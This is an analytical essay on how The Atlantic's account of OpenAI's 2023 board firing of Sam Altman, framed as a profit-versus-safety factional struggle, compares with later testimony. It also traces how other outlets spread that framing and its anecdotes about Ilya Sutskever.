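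Even this narrower complaint is about safety as well as honesty. The directors did not test models themselves. They relied on executives to tell them which checks applied and whether a model had passed, so they could not supervise safety if what the chief executive told them about it was unreliable. They could object even if they believed GPT-4 Turbo was harmless. WilmerHale's finding that "product safety" did not cause the firing may therefore be right in a narrow sense, if the lawyers meant that no director thought a particular product was dangerous.

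An earlier incident was more serious because Microsoft did skip a review, releasing an early version of GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval. McCauley learned of the release from an employee as she left a board meeting. Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman had briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* calls the release one of the "red flags" that led to the firing. The directors again complained about both the missing review and Altman's failure to tell them.

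But both incidents could have happened without two ideological camps. An executive who wanted to release models as fast as possible could still object to being misinformed about the legal department's advice, and Murati, who had led the development of ChatGPT, did not oppose releasing products.

### Which of the report's claims hold up

Hao and Warzel were right that OpenAI's staff disagreed about commercialization. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on products during her time there. In an email quoted by Farrow and Marantz, Jan Leike, co-leader of the superalignment team, complained to directors after GPT-4's release that OpenAI put products and revenue first, research on making models more capable second, and safety third. Four people who worked on or closely with his team said it received between 1% and 2% of the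 company's computing power, not the promised 20%, although OpenAI disputes this. There is also good evidence that Sutskever was growing more alarmed. A former employee remembered him warning a staff meeting that almost everyone would eventually have to switch to safety work.

The report's explanation fits the timing of events less well. The Atlantic presented ChatGPT's success as the event that upset the balance inside OpenAI, but ChatGPT probably worsened problems that already existed. On 30 September 2022, two months before the launch, Murati wrote Altman a list of complaints about "constant panic", shifting priorities and doing everything fast. She objected that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not seem to mind how the company reached it. Sutskever testified that by the time of the firing he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year",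 so his doubts had begun by about the time of the launch.

The report's weakest main claim is that the firing was the "culmination" of a struggle between two ideological extremes. The people who brought it about don't look much like one ideological camp. Murati supplied most of the evidence and then wanted Altman back. Sutskever had rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley that year. When Toner published a paper in October 2023 that praised Anthropic, he thought doing so was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic and the directors discussed a merger the weekend after the firing that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it.

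Fear of advanced AI still mattered because it affected how much dishonesty the directors would tolerate. Early on 20 November, Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and didn't want his "hand on agi". Sutskever also confirmed an allegation in the staff letter, recalling that Toner told executives the destruction of OpenAI would be consistent with its mission. He rejected that position in the circumstances. Directors of an ordinary software company might have accepted a chief executive who told people what they wanted to hear, but these directors thought Altman might one day control the most powerful technology ever made. McCauley testified that the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher".

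Many of the article's details about daily life at OpenAI, such as broken monitoring tools and overstretched trust-and-safety staff, remain untested because lawyers arguing over a charity's obligations had little reason to ask about them. The later evidence doesn't contradict these details, and the employees who described them were in a good position to know. It is harder to say whether the directors would have tolerated the same behaviour from a chief executive who released products more slowly. If they would have, commercialization mattered more to the firing than any of them has acknowledged.

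## How the report influenced public understanding

The idea that OpenAI had split over profit and safety was already circulating when Hao and Warzel published their article. On the night of the firing, Kara Swisher, a technology reporter with sources close to the company, posted on X that Altman's push for profit and speed had clashed with a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. One of her sources called the firing a coup, and another called it the right move. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* collected her posts and a report by Ars Technica, which cited her sources' view that Altman had gone "too far, too fast" at DevDay. Insiders gave Ars Technica a more personal version, in which Sutskever objected to Altman's management style and taste for publicity.

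Sutskever himself encouraged the first version. When employees asked him about a coup that Friday, he said the board was "doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit".

The New York Times described a similar rift that weekend. In a passage Goudarzi quoted in the Bulletin, the Times reported that Sutskever was increasingly alarmed about the technology's risks and thought Altman was paying them too little attention. By Saturday afternoon, Mollman (2023) had introduced Fortune's readers to the man at the centre of the shake-up in *Who is Ilya Sutskever* and asked why he was "so worried about AI superintelligence going rogue".

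Others had already attributed Altman's firing to factions within OpenAI. Hao and Warzel added a year of history to that explanation, including a rushed launch, failing servers and a wave of fraud, along with scenes that other writers could retell.

### Who cited the article, and for what

The day after publication, Willison called the article outstanding and wrote that it contained details he hadn't seen elsewhere. He added that it "strongly supports the theory" that disagreements over commercialization and safety led to the firing.

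Goudarzi wrote that the reason for Altman's removal was unclear, then quoted The Atlantic's sentence about a power struggle and presented the Times report on Sutskever as echoing it. The Atlantic and the Times both relied on unnamed sources and may have shared some of them, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* quoted the same sentence and the argument that ChatGPT had upset a "tenuous equilibrium" between the two sides.

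Mathew Ingram was more careful in Columbia Journalism Review on 30 November. He quoted Hao and Warzel only on how ChatGPT had widened existing rifts, and discussed two other theories about the firing. Anonymous sources had told Reuters about a research result called Q*, apparently a model that could do basic maths unaided, but Ingram noted that other sources had since cast doubt on this theory. The other theory was that Altman had quarrelled with Toner over her academic paper, a dispute Ingram considered a small version of the wider argument about how fast to develop AI. He concluded that the people who wanted to go faster had won, and quoted the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI". In drawing that conclusion, Ingram assumed the factional explanation was right, even though he had left the cause open.

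These writers named the article, so it clearly influenced them. Its effect on the wider public is much harder to establish because Swisher, Bloomberg and the Times offered the same explanation. Someone who never read The Atlantic could have learned it from them, and a columnist who wrote about two camps without citing a source could have taken the idea from any of these outlets.

### The effigy, the chant and the bunker

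The stories about Sutskever are easier to trace because other outlets credited them to The Atlantic. Hao and Warzel had presented his burning of an effigy at a staff retreat as a symbol of OpenAI's commitment. Business Insider retold the story on 20 November under a headline saying that he had burned it to show his commitment to safe AI. Its first sentence also made the gesture a personal one, and the article mentioned OpenAI's commitment only further down. The same article reported that fears about the speed of AI development appeared to have prompted the firing, "with Sutskever at the center". This made the burning, which had happened months earlier, look like evidence of why he had voted against Altman.

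In the published transcript of Hao's conversation with Hendrix, where Hao explains the chant "feel the AGI", it appears as "fuel the AGI". The change is small, but the new wording is nearly the opposite of what Sutskever, who worried about the speed of AI development, would have wanted people to chant.

Hao added another story in May 2025, when The Atlantic ran an excerpt from *Empire of AI*. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes it at length. In the summer of 2023, Sutskever was explaining a plan to a group of new researchers and began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", when one of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would definitely build one before it released AGI, because governments would badly want the technology and OpenAI's main scientists would need protection, but that going in would be optional.

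Hao's source for this conversation was one researcher who was there. Two other people told her that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. The researcher also said that Sutskever belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally, a rapture", the moment in some Christian teaching when believers are taken up to heaven. Hao did not report Sutskever using the word himself.

Hao had one witness to the conversation and two people who confirmed that Sutskever often talked about a bunker. Other outlets described this sourcing less exactly when they repeated the story. Al-Sibai wrote in Futurism's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* that two other people present had confirmed the exchange. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, attributed the line about the bunker being optional to "people present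 at the time". The difference matters most for judging the tone of the remark. If Sutskever often talked about a bunker, he probably meant something by it, but the only evidence of whether he was joking that day is one person's memory.

Al-Sibai also wrote that Sutskever "led the coup" and that he seemed to have changed sides to protect himself. In 2023, Hao had not known whether Sutskever started the effort to remove Altman or joined it. In her 2025 account, his resolve weakened when he saw that OpenAI might fall apart, which is a less selfish motive.

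Hao contributed to the caricature too. She had described Sutskever to Hendrix as a "mystic philosopher mad scientist type", and Al-Sibai also called him a mad scientist. But the excerpt portrayed him as more complicated. People around him thought he was both "boomer and doomer", more excited about AGI and more afraid of it than before, and he had begun to spend half his time on safety. According to Hao's sources, he believed Altman's behaviour was making sound safety decisions less likely and also slowing down research. Neither Futurism nor Fortune repeated the second complaint, which is unexpected from the supposed leader of a camp that wanted to go slower.

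### Fear, faith and fitness to govern

Business Insider took the burning of the effigy as a sign of sincere concern about safety. Other writers saw the conflict as religious, though they didn't necessarily get the idea from The Atlantic. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* described the firing as a religious schism and credited the idea to "many tech observers". It didn't mention Hao, Warzel, the chant or the effigy. The article applied the comparison to both sides, casting Altman as a preacher of AGI and his opponents as believers who feared they were going too far.

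Mike Solana used religious language to attack the board. In *OpenAI, the Complete Story*, written for the technology newsletter Pirate Wires, he said that "decel cult members" had taken over the nonprofit. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) He meant mainly the directors with ties to effective altruism, and wondered whether they had taken Sutskever in. He argued that such people were unfit to run an important company. The piece isn't evidence of the Atlantic article's influence, because Solana didn't cite the article or use its anecdotes, though the one about chanting would have suited his argument. He also asked whether the industry's loud support for Altman came from a cult of its own.

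Hao's interpretation is closer to The Nation's. In an interview that Democracy Now! rebroadcast in July 2026 as *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she described "quasi-religious movements" in Silicon Valley and argued that the idea of AGI has no scientific grounding. She also told TechCrunch, in *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI evangelists*, that people can become so absorbed in a belief system that they lose touch with reality. Hao was criticizing the whole industry, including people who wanted to sell AI as fast as possible, whereas Solana was attacking one side on behalf of the other.

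It is unclear from the anecdotes which of these readings is right. The holiday party was within weeks of ChatGPT's launch, and Hao told Hendrix that everyone at OpenAI felt on top of the world then. Employees had also told her that Sutskever was a multimillionaire, and she thought wealth and success had made him more outlandish. The effigy may have been partly a joke, since Burning Man, a festival popular with Bay Area technology workers, gets its name from the burning of a large wooden figure. None of this helps much in judging whether he was fit to be a director, and his admission under oath that he never checked the screenshots in his memo is far more useful.

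### Did the safety story help OpenAI?

Hendrix had a different worry about the coverage. Introducing his interview with Hao on 26 November 2023, he predicted that the chaos would benefit OpenAI in the long run. He reasoned that people who believed the board had fired Altman over rapid advances without adequate safeguards would also believe that OpenAI's products were "both powerful and fearsome". He wrote that this belief, together with the speculation about a breakthrough, amounted to a marketing boost.

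Parts of the Atlantic article support him. Its account of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever burning an effigy of a dangerous AI makes the technology seem formidable, as does Hinton's comment that rapid progress had convinced Sutskever that AGI was near. Those passages could raise a reader's opinion of what OpenAI had built. The rest of the article is poor advertising, because the overloaded servers, broken monitoring tool and shortage of people to deal with fraud make the company look disorganized.

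OpenAI's leaders also didn't behave as though they wanted the publicity. Lightcap and Shear both denied that safety was the reason for Altman's firing. The crisis wasn't obviously good for business while it lasted, either. *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a December 2023 New York Times reconstruction reprinted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, reported that customers were considering other suppliers and Google was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who helped found Google's AI laboratory, told the Times that the company's "aura of invulnerability has been shaken".

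But Hendrix was writing about the story's effect, which doesn't depend on whether anyone at OpenAI planned it or whether the fear was real. Big Think similarly wrote, in its introduction to a later interview with Hao, that OpenAI's mission may have reflected a genuine fear about AGI and still worked as a "marketing ploy" that motivated employees and attracted investors. The objection is plausible, but Hendrix offered no sales figures or surveys, and OpenAI's later growth can't prove it because ChatGPT was already popular.

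### From factions to honesty

The factional explanation lasted partly because the directors offered so little alternative. According to the Times reconstruction, they told about 15 OpenAI executives on the afternoon of the firing that Altman had lied to the board, but said they couldn't elaborate for legal reasons. Their outside lawyer had advised them to limit what they said in public. When Nadella phoned D'Angelo to ask whether Altman had done anything nefarious, D'Angelo said no and spoke in generalities.

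The Times reconstruction drew on interviews with more than 25 people and combined the two explanations. Its reporters wrote that the directors believed Altman had been dishonest, and that the firing was also "the culmination of years of simmering tensions" between people alarmed by AI and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige. Hao and Warzel had also used "culmination", but the word is common in journalism and the Times had its own sources. Two people familiar with some directors' thinking told the Times that those directors saw ChatGPT's success as incompatible with making AI safe. Their account is better evidence for the factional explanation than anything Hao and Warzel could get from employees. But the story also described specific disputes over Altman's honesty, including the one over what he had told other directors about McCauley and Toner.

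Hao had told Hendrix that she expected the conflict to reach a crisis again because employees strongly opposed to Altman's commercial approach were still at the company. In May 2024, after a series of departures and new questions about safety, Fortune published a story headlined *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*. The story fits her prediction, though Fortune could have reached the same idea independently by observing the continuing disagreement.

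The emphasis changed in 2025. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* credited a new book with the most thorough explanation so far and asked whether it would have mattered if people had known at the time. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that people had first attributed the firing to concerns about Altman's leadership and communication with the board, particularly on AI safety, but that reporters had since found that Murati, Sutskever and other executives questioned whether he was suitable for the job. Fortune cited an Atlantic article by Hao for Murati's view, so the magazine that had helped popularize the factional explanation was now a source for the main competing explanation, through the same reporter.

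In May 2025, Hetzner and Ivanova wrote that ChatGPT had set off a "funding gold rush" that Sutskever couldn't control, and that the board acted on his and Murati's concerns that Altman was putting revenue ahead of transparency. After Sutskever's deposition became public that autumn, Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* focused on his doubts about Altman's leadership and the breakdown of trust inside the company.

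By the time of the trial in May 2026, Altman's honesty was a familiar subject. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, presented Murati's testimony as the latest evidence of a "long-alleged perfidy". Farrow's New Yorker investigation had appeared a month earlier. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he said people already knew the board had fired Altman over some version of alleged dishonesty. He praised Hao's and Hagey's work on the story, but said the public had lacked a definitive account of the alleged proof.
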